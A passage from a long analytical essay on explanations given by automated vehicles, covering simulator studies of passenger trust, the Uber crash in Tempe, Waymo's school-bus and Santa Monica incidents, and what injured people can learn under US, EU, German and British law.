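A car can announce what it is doing, why, or both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these messages in a driving simulator at Stanford. Sixty-four students each drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. They steered, but the car braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. Depending on their group, they heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", or nothing.

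Students who heard only "Car is braking" drifted over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, although the car controlled only the brakes. Students who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", steered no better or worse than those who heard nothing.

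The students who heard the full message steered best but reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason were the most positive. Koo and colleagues suspect that the longer message was too much to process while driving. They still recommend the full message for critical situations, but a carmaker that chose messages by customer satisfaction would reject it.

The safety result needs to be replicated. Each group had only about 16 students, and of six driving measures, including collisions and speeding, only drifting off the road differed significantly. If the six measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about a quarter of the time at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The result also concerns people who are still steering, so it is weak evidence about robotaxi passengers.

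Drivers can also like getting more information even when it makes them less safe, so their preferences are evidently a poor guide to how well they drive with a message. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study in which the 39 participants preferred more information, though it may have slowed their response to hazards. *Explainability in Automated Driving*, by Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), cites 2025 research by Avetisyan and colleagues in which people trusted the car most when it explained what detected objects meant for its behaviour, but those explanations also increased their mental workload.

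### Vague words that hide mistakes

Passengers might want a detailed account of what the car has noticed, but details can expose the software's mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in virtual-reality headsets for three automated drives of about four minutes each. On one drive, a voice used vague terms, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car and "road user" for a pedestrian. On the other two, it used specific terms. One of these drives had one wrong explanation out of 22, which might, for example, call a car a van. The other had 12 wrong out of 24, and the voice might announce a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing.

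Errors in the explanations had a much clearer effect on passengers than the amount of detail. On a seven-point scale, people rated how safe they felt at 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly all correct, and 3.86 with specific ones that were wrong half the time. Their anxiety ratings were 2.81, 2.79 and 3.93. The paper's abstract reports that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when there were few errors, but the difference between 4.93 and 4.89 is not statistically significant.

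Detailed explanations may still make passengers want to take control of the car. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of what appear to be the same 39 people, reported a stronger wish to take over when explanations were specific, even though only one of them was wrong. The later paper reports a significant difference only between the vague explanations and those that were half wrong. Neither analysis included a drive without explanations, so they can't show whether any of these messages is better than no explanation.

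Vague explanations can keep passengers comfortable while making it harder for them to judge how much to trust the car. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the car has correctly identified a cyclist or mistaken her for a van. If a company's software misidentified half the objects it detected, the company could probably make passengers calmer by switching to vague terms, without fixing the software. In the experiment this calm was harmless because the errors never affected the driving. On a real street they might, since a car that predicts a cyclist's movements as if she were a van may leave her too little room.

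A passenger who can't take over has little use for information about the car's errors during the ride, and constant news of small errors may only frighten her. She could use it when deciding whether to get in. A company could reasonably keep the car's spoken explanations simple as long as it published the error rates.

### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They showed 232 people in the United States 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives, with scenes such as slowing for a pedestrian or merging on a highway. Each person saw nine scenes three times. Only the explanation changed between viewings, both on the dashboard and in a spoken message.

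When a car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another explanation gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. The worst also gave the wrong action, "Merging right".

| What people reported | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
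| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident. Even with correct explanations, nearly two-thirds of the answers favoured taking control.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the words had changed, but the lower ratings may be reasonable. Someone who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has learned that some part of the software has misidentified a person. If the planner relies on the same part, its next mistake could hurt somebody. The mistake may have nothing to do with the driving if a separate program writes the sentences, but a passenger can't tell whether that is the case.

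The experiment probably made errors easier to notice than on an ordinary ride, because people watched each scene three times and had nothing else to do. A passenger looking at her phone might accept "a cyclist is crossing" without checking.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. An explanation counted as "correct" if it matched the scene, whether or not it identified what caused the braking. People would presumably rate an unfaithful explanation just as highly if it fitted what they could see, so a company that used such ratings to improve its explanations would be training them to sound plausible.

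These experiments also can't show whether explanations calibrate trust. Kaufman and colleagues, and Omeiza and colleagues in the virtual-reality study, tested explanations only in cars that always drove correctly. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to include cars that drive badly and check whether explanations help people trust those cars less.

### Showing what the car has detected

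Passengers may get much of what they want without being told what caused the car's behavior. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested mixed-reality displays that added images to the passenger's view in real vehicles on the road. They compared showing what the car perceived, what it attended to, and both. They also compared displays that were always on with displays that appeared only in risky traffic.

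Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort. It had these benefits even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did. *AR4CAD*, a smaller simulator study with 18 people, similarly found that trust depended heavily on seeing the car's driving decisions and information about other road users, and less on information about particular locations.

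This is encouraging for designers, because an outline around a pedestrian is much easier to produce than a faithful explanation of a neural planner. But the outline can be a side output that the planner never uses, as it is in Tesla's system. Until the car drove towards the pedestrian, passengers would probably feel just as safe if the planner were ignoring her.

A passenger may also know what is on the road without knowing what the car will do about it. Researchers can test directly whether people can predict this by stopping a recording and asking what happens next, as the online studies of CW-Net did. Someone who reports high trust but guesses wrongly has come to feel safe without understanding the car.

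### Before, during and after the manoeuvre

Lionel Robert's group at the University of Michigan found that explanations build trust only when they come before the car acts. "Explanations in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things," he says in DBusiness' *Report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. Kim and colleagues' *TimelyTale* cites two experiments with the same result. One of them, *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), told participants in advance that the car could drive as well as the average person and obeyed all traffic laws, and gave them no way to take control. Any extra trust therefore shows that early explanations reassured participants, but doesn't show that they got better at judging the car.

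A car has time to explain its actions in advance when it plans to avoid a traffic jam, which is the example DBusiness gives, but not in an emergency. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 2.3 seconds. A voice speaking 150 words a minute takes 2.8 seconds to say "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road", so the car stops before the sentence ends. If the car waited for the sentence to end before braking, it would travel another 39 metres towards the pedestrian. Waiting for the shorter warning "Obstacle ahead" would add 11 metres.

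*To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), a user study of which driving scenes need explanations, found that people mainly want them at critical moments such as near-collisions. Those moments also leave the least time for an explanation, and the car should brake before giving one.

One way around this is to give information when the risk begins to rise, before the emergency. In their on-road study, Kim and colleagues showed that software could use the estimated risk in traffic to time explanations. The explanations helped most when passengers felt overwhelmed. For *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues recorded when passengers on real roads asked for explanations in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden driver. The vehicle's motion and the passengers' physiological signals were especially useful for predicting when they would want an explanation.

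Timing should also depend on what the person has already noticed. Rakotonirainy and colleagues note that if a supervising driver has seen a pedestrian about to cross, explaining that the car is slowing for him only adds to her workload. If she hasn't seen him, the same explanation could be critical to safety. They propose using her gaze to judge whether she has seen him. Gaze is an imperfect guide, because a driver can look at a mattress on a motorway without understanding what it means for the car. The software may not recognise the mattress either, since some systems can brake for an object in the car's path without identifying it.

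### What a display outside the car can convey

A pedestrian at the kerb may not be able to tell at first from an approaching car's movement whether it will stop. A car travelling at 36 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, is still doing 29 km/h after one second, which is hard to distinguish from not braking at all. A light on the outside of the car that came on as soon as the planner committed to stopping would show the pedestrian earlier that the car was going to stop.

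"I am stopping" signals a car's intention, which a pedestrian can check within seconds. Adding "because of you" is sometimes useful, because she can't tell from "I am stopping" alone whether the car is stopping for her or only for a red light. If the planner has overlooked her and the car has stopped only for the light, it may set off when the light turns green, even if she is still in the road. A car that has stopped for her should wait.

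A designer could convey most of this difference without claiming anything about causes, by having the car signal a longer intention, such as "I will wait until you have crossed". The pedestrian could rely on that promise whether the planner, a safety layer or a remote operator was responsible for keeping it. "Safe to cross" would be riskier, because the car can't control another vehicle that may be coming up in the next lane.

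Messages from automated vehicles to pedestrians are difficult to test realistically. In *Augmented reality for supporting the interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Aleva, Tabone and colleagues tested augmented reality, which adds images to a person's view of the street, outdoors with 28 participants and an approaching automated vehicle. They note that earlier research on augmented reality for pedestrians mostly relied on online questionnaires or virtual environments. Augmented reality can give each pedestrian a separate message, whereas everyone at the crossing sees the same light on a car, so two people on opposite sides may both think it is meant for them.

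The evidence about reasons, as opposed to signals, comes from people inside the car. The experiments by Koo, Omeiza, Kaufman and their colleagues all put participants, many of whom were students, in the position of a driver or passenger. Explanations would need separate testing with children and old people, who are most at risk from a misunderstanding at a crossing. Reed and colleagues asked the British public how a self-driving bus should behave, but that is different from asking what an injured pedestrian would want to know.

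Even passengers have had little say in what explanations contain. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies which found that developers mostly decided this, with little involvement from users. Someone hit by a self-driving car might want to know whether it detected her, how fast it was going and whether it could have stopped. She might not care about the features that make explanations pleasant to hear during a ride.

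### Judging an explained swerve

In some of the scenes that Kaufman and colleagues used, the car does divide risk between people, such as when it overtakes a cyclist or crosses the centre line to pass a slow vehicle. The researchers asked about comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. They did not ask whether the car had divided the risk fairly, and a passenger might be comfortable with a pass that frightened the cyclist.

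The results suggest that explanations matter less when more is at stake. People were less comfortable relying on the car in scenes they rated as more harmful, whatever the explanation. Once the analysis accounted for harm, they were more willing to rely on it in difficult scenes, so danger seems to put them off rather than difficulty. A wrong reason also lowered comfort less in the more harmful scenes. Perhaps the danger occupied their attention, or perhaps their comfort was already too low to fall much further. If the danger did distract them, people may be worst at noticing a bad explanation when the ethical choice matters most.

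An experiment on ethical choices would need to separate explanation from justification. Suppose a car swerves towards a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian. Researchers could show one group "Swerving to avoid a pedestrian" and another "Swerving to avoid a pedestrian, closer to a cyclist". A third group could read the second message plus a statement that the swerve lowered the total risk of injury. The shortest message is true but leaves out the cyclist, who bears the risk, so higher approval for it would not show that people accept the choice.

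The researchers would also have to vary the facts. In one version, the swerve might give the cyclist a 1 per cent chance of serious injury to spare the pedestrian a 10 per cent chance. In another, the figures would be reversed, and the explanation would falsely claim that the swerve lowered the total risk. If the claim raised approval equally in both versions, it would be persuading people without helping them to judge. Asking some participants to imagine being the cyclist would show whether they accept the reason only when somebody else bears the risk.

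## What can an injured person find out after a crash, and by what right?

After a crash, an injured person can learn little beyond what the car recorded, and often only if somebody makes the company share it. Lundgren discusses the crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. That case shows how much investigators can learn from a good record. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to finish its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which follows the software's output from the first radar detection to the impact.

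### Six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 44 mph. Uber's software gave every detected object a label, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and some labels had a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from any such goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

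| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
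| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded its record of her movement and treated her as stationary. When it kept a label long enough to measure her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have helped, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while the label stayed the same. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for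 jaywalkers.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg at that point. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. If they had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

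At the end of the second, the design allowed hard braking only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software planned a gentle slowdown that would have made little difference. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car manoeuvre violently. The delay was an ethical choice that engineers had written down, because it spared passengers and the drivers behind them some needless hard braking but put anyone who really was in front of the car at greater risk. Uber relied on the operator to protect that person, but she was looking at her phone.

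Investigators also considered what other software would have done. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Both results are plausible, but each came from a company with an interest in the answer.

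### What an end-to-end model would have left

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash this way because Uber's system was modular and stored its labels, predicted paths and plans. Uber gave investigators the data and a playback of the last seconds. They could check the car's speed against Volvo's own recorders, but they depended on Uber for the labels. The log also doesn't show why the system labeled the same woman "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next.

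With an end-to-end model, the record would have contained the sensor data, the car's speed, the chosen trajectory and the commands to the brakes and steering. Investigators could have seen from it that the car drove on towards a woman whom its sensors could detect, but not why. In the real case, the log showed what to repair, and Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The developer of an end-to-end model might have had to add recordings of people crossing at night, retrain the network and test whether the car stopped.

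Investigators could still rerun such a model on altered recordings, for example with a crosswalk added. They would need the exact software version, which the NTSB's report identifies for the Tempe car, and a company willing or obliged to run it. The one-second delay would have been easy to find in either design, as long as it was a hand-written rule outside the network.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

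Waymo's hybrid software lies between these two designs, and the company has given a partial cause for one fault. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo.

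Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo identified the fault in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

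This explanation identifies the part that changed and the wrong conclusion that followed, which was enough to design a remedy. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over remaining stopped for a school bus. The new ordering is also a moral judgement, since it ranks the safety of children who may be crossing above the progress of traffic. But the filing does not explain why the new prediction method produced the wrong conclusion. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates, the same field contains only "NR".

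After the update, another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, for what seems to be a different reason. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. To someone on the pavement, this would have looked just like the fault that had led to Waymo's recall. The stored question and answer point to a human mistake, but they don't explain why the software needed help. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

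On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The cause it gave in 2025 may explain the 12 citations it covered but not the later incidents. NHTSA says it will also determine what caused those.

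### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, relies on video from the car and a school camera. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph, where the limit was 25. It braked, but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

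In *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*, Cota-Robles (2026) reports Waymo's account that the girl "suddenly entered the roadway" and that the car braked hard, slowing from 17 to 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also claims that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Education Week, 2026).

If the model is right, this is a good answer to the charge that the car reacted too slowly. It leaves out the choice made before the girl appeared, which was to pass a queue of cars beside a school at 17 mph. The car had left a 15 mph zone only 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, and by Waymo's figures

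$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 > 225 = 15^2$$

If the car had still been going 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The comparison is rough, because a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when she was somewhere else, but it shows how much the outcome could depend on a difference of 2 mph.

The regulator, NHTSA, is asking about that choice. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it says it will investigate whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It has asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, how the company sets speeds in school zones, and what caused the behaviour. Waymo replied, but its answers appear to have been removed from the public copy, so the girl's parents can apparently read only the questions.

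### What American law gives an injured pedestrian

To compare the legal rules, imagine that a driverless car with an end-to-end planner swerves onto the pavement and breaks a woman's hip. A van was edging out of a side street at the time. The car may have swerved to protect its passenger from the van, or it may have reacted to a shadow. The woman sues the company but cannot show why the car swerved.

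In the United States, federal Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision five days after it happened. NHTSA publishes data from these reports, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information. The woman might learn from the data that the crash was on record, and perhaps which software version the car was running, but probably not why it swerved.

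NHTSA can demand much more. In the school-bus investigation, its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move. It also required "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to any collision or possible traffic violation. If the video did not make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced it. NHTSA had demanded such explanations in an earlier Waymo investigation. A company that fails to answer risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

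This is close to a legal right to an explanation, but the regulator holds it. The woman can complain to NHTSA but can't make it investigate, and if it does, it may keep the company's answers confidential. The request also works best for software that predicts other road users' paths. The company in her case could supply the car's planned path, but its network might not produce a separate prediction to compare with it.

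If the NTSB investigates the crash, an injured person can read its report, but federal law bars her from using it as evidence in a suit for damages. The law does not bar the factual reports that NTSB investigators place in the public docket. Both kinds of report may come late. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report on those incidents to take 12 to 24 months.

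Her own lawsuit gives her the most direct access. In the stage called discovery, she can demand documents and data relevant to her claim, and her lawyer can question the company's engineers under oath. The judge can limit requests that cost too much for what the case is worth, and can order her side to keep trade secrets confidential. If nobody at the company knows why the network made the car swerve, she will need an expert to test it, normally at her own expense.

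She may not need to prove the exact cause to win. Many American courts let a jury infer that a product was defective when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and the evidence rules out other causes. A car that mounts an empty pavement on a clear day would be a good example. In her case, the company would point to the van and argue that the car had avoided a worse crash. To answer that, she would want to rerun the recording without the van.

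### Access to personal data in Europe

If the same crash happened in an EU country, the woman could begin by asking the company what personal data it holds about her and requesting a copy. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles her to both, normally within a month. Video in which she is identifiable is personal data, so she has a good claim to the footage of herself, though the company may have to blur other people. A stored record of her position and movement probably counts as personal data too. Her claim to the planned trajectory and the network's weights is weaker, because they mostly describe the car.

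Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that arose when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to that person's data, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

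That is a counterfactual explanation, and it would suit the woman well. The company could rerun the recording without the van and tell her whether the car would still have swerved. But the duty is tied to decisions under Article 22, which covers those based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

It is uncertain whether a swerve is such a decision. A broken hip is a significant effect, and in *SCHUFA* (2023), another case about credit scores, the court read the word "decision" broadly. But the GDPR's own examples, a refused credit application and online recruitment without human involvement, both involve a company evaluating a particular person. The planner did not evaluate the woman as an individual and may not have registered her at all. If the car was Level 2, the company could also argue that a driver was supervising, so the decision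 was not solely automated.

Another argument against calling a manoeuvre a decision is that Article 22 would then generally prohibit it. The exceptions are explicit consent from the person affected, a contract with her that makes the decision necessary, or a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. A pedestrian has neither consented nor made a contract with the company, so if every manoeuvre that could seriously injure her were a decision about her, driverless cars would need a law that specifically authorised those decisions. A court would probably hesitate to impose that requirement through a privacy law. The woman should therefore ask for her data under Article 15, but she can't count on getting the reason for the swerve.

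### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a "right to explanation" when a decision involving an AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand that whoever used the system clearly explain what part it played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. At first sight, this fits the woman's case better than the GDPR does.

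However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. It does not cover critical infrastructure, a category on that list that includes safety components used to manage road traffic. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, which lists products with their own safety laws. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in those products from almost all of the Act, including Article 86. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new approval rules for vehicles. Such rules could improve what cars record, but they would not necessarily give an injured person a right to ask for the records.

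The 2026 amendments do not appear to help her. The Commission's proposal kept vehicles in the exempt group, and its main change for high-risk systems was to postpone the duties that apply to them. Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation unless she can show that someone used a listed system to make a separate decision about her.

### When the proof is too difficult

The new EU Product Liability Directive offers her much more, although its purpose is compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An older car generally falls under the 1985 directive, which requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and contains no comparable duty to disclose evidence.

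Under the new directive she still starts with that burden, but she has ways to lighten it. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as video of the car on the pavement and her medical records, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That evidence could include the sensor recordings, the software version and the results of earlier tests. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, so a file of billions of weights probably wouldn't be enough.

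The court presumes that the car was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury under ordinary circumstances. The second route may be her easiest if the recording shows no hazard, since a car plainly should not drive onto a pavement for no reason, although the van makes the malfunction less obvious.

The directive also provides for cases in which disclosure doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the company hands over everything and its engineers honestly say that they can't tell why the network swerved. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

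- Despite the disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- She shows that the defect, or the causal link, is likely.

According to the directive's preamble, machine learning is one technology that can make proof this difficult, and she need not explain how the AI system works to show that the difficulty exists. For the second condition, she needs evidence about the car's behaviour. Suppose her expert erases the van from the recording and runs 200 variations of the scene with different light and speeds, and the car mounts the pavement in 120. Without the van there is nothing to avoid, so these results would make a defect likely, even though nobody has found the cause inside the network.

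It is less clear whether she can make the company run those tests. The duty to disclose covers evidence the company already has. The preamble extends it to documents the company would have to create by compiling or classifying that evidence, but running a network on altered footage goes further than that. Much will depend on national procedure, including whether a court appoints its own expert.

The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the car swerves this way only when a van is pulling out and that staying in its lane would have caused a worse collision. To do this, it needs evidence of what its network was responding to, so an opaque network is a problem for the company too. This gives makers a financial reason to keep good records and to build software they can test after a crash.

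Such a defence would raise the question of whether the car's choice was justified. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the car swerved to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk of serious injury and gave the woman on the pavement a 30 per cent risk, the judge would still have to decide whether it fell short of the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive contains no rule for dividing risk between people, so the first such judgments could shape the standard that makers train their networks to meet.

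She may also win without learning the reason, because a presumed defect is enough for compensation. The company could offer her a settlement before the court orders any disclosure.

### Recorded data in Germany and under UN rules

Under German law, compensation depends even less on explaining the crash. The Road Traffic Act generally requires the keeper of a vehicle, meaning the person or firm that runs it, to pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody was at fault. When an automated or autonomous system was driving, liability for death and injury is capped at 10 million euros per accident. The woman must show that the car injured her, which is easy, but why it swerved hardly matters.

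For anyone who does want the reason, the same Act requires certain vehicles to record data. Other rules on recording and reporting cover different data and give access to different people:

| Rule | What the vehicle or company must record or report | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, driverless vehicles | Position, speed, acceleration, weather, software status, commands from outside, active safety systems | The federal vehicle authority, and people who need it for a claim after an accident |
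| German Road Traffic Act, cars that share the driving with a person | Place and time of each change of control, requests to take over, technical faults | Authorities that police traffic, and people who need it for a claim after an accident |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Times of switching on and off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | Whoever national law allows |
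| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | A report on each crash it covers | NHTSA |

The German rules for driverless vehicles fit the woman's case well. The keeper has to store the data after accidents and near-accidents, and whenever the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly. She can demand from the keeper the data she needs for her claim. She could then find out whether someone had sent the car a command from outside, as in the Austin incident, or whether a safety system had intervened. If neither had happened, she would have reason to suspect the planner. But the required data do not include the objects that the software detected, its predictions or the trajectories it rejected. If the Tempe car had stored only the required data, there would have been no record of the changing labels.

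The data for automated lane keeping are even narrower and mostly show whether the person or the system was driving. That matters a great deal when a driver and a manufacturer blame each other, but less when the car has no driver.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a wider regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts such rules, for a vote in June. A new regulation normally takes effect no sooner than about six months after adoption, so this one could hardly bind anyone before 2027. The draft would require makers to argue the safety of their systems with evidence, monitor their cars on the road and report serious incidents to the authorities. An authority could use those reports to find a fault that recurs across a fleet, but an individual would still depend on national law to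 see the reports.

### Inspectors in Great Britain

In Great Britain the woman would claim from the car's insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. As in Germany, she would have to prove that the car caused her injury but not what went wrong in the software. If the insurer then tried to recover the money from the manufacturer, the dispute about the network would be between those two companies.

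The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles, much as other inspectors investigate air and rail accidents. They can enter premises and require people to provide information and evidence. Under the Act, their purpose is to understand and reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

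Engineers may speak more freely about a neural network when an investigation aims to prevent the next crash. Inspectors could also compare the woman's crash with similar ones across a fleet, which she could not do from her own records. But she has no right to make them investigate her crash. If they did, they might find that the car had swerved because of a shadow, and she would probably learn this from their report, perhaps long after the insurer had paid her.

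## Can the ethical judgement be written as a short, readable model?

The ethical judgement might fit into a transparent model, such as a short formula or a list of rules, in which a reader can see how an input leads to an output. A car may need a neural network to recognise people and predict their movements, but once it has estimated who might get hurt and how badly, it only has to compare a few numbers. A formula that shows how the car weighs one person's risk against another's would make it much easier for a judge to decide whether the car divided risk acceptably.

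### One value for each kind of victim

Researchers can look for a short, readable model by recording what people choose and finding the simplest rule that predicts it. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane or sometimes in only one lane, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups.

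Their formula gives each obstacle a single number, its value of life. The chance that a driver spares a boy and hits a man depends on the difference between their values:

$$P(\text{spare the boy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_{\text{boy}} - v_{\text{man}})}}$$

The fitted values were 2.76 for the boy and 2.12 for the man, which gives a probability of 65.5 per cent.

The formula correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, correctly predicted 89.3 per cent. Each pair had come up about six times, which is too few to estimate its number well.

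The high score is little evidence of how well the model predicts hard choices. A version with just five values (for an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans and groups) scored 91.2 per cent, so most of the accuracy comes from choices that hardly anyone disputes, such as hitting an object to spare a person. Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. Including them would have lowered the score to roughly 90 per cent.

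When drivers had only one second, the formula's accuracy fell to 80.8 per cent. Drivers who could have steered into an empty lane hit the obstacle 12 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent when they had four seconds. An algorithm would choose more consistently than a driver under such pressure, and Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that it would often choose better.

### Using a network to improve a formula

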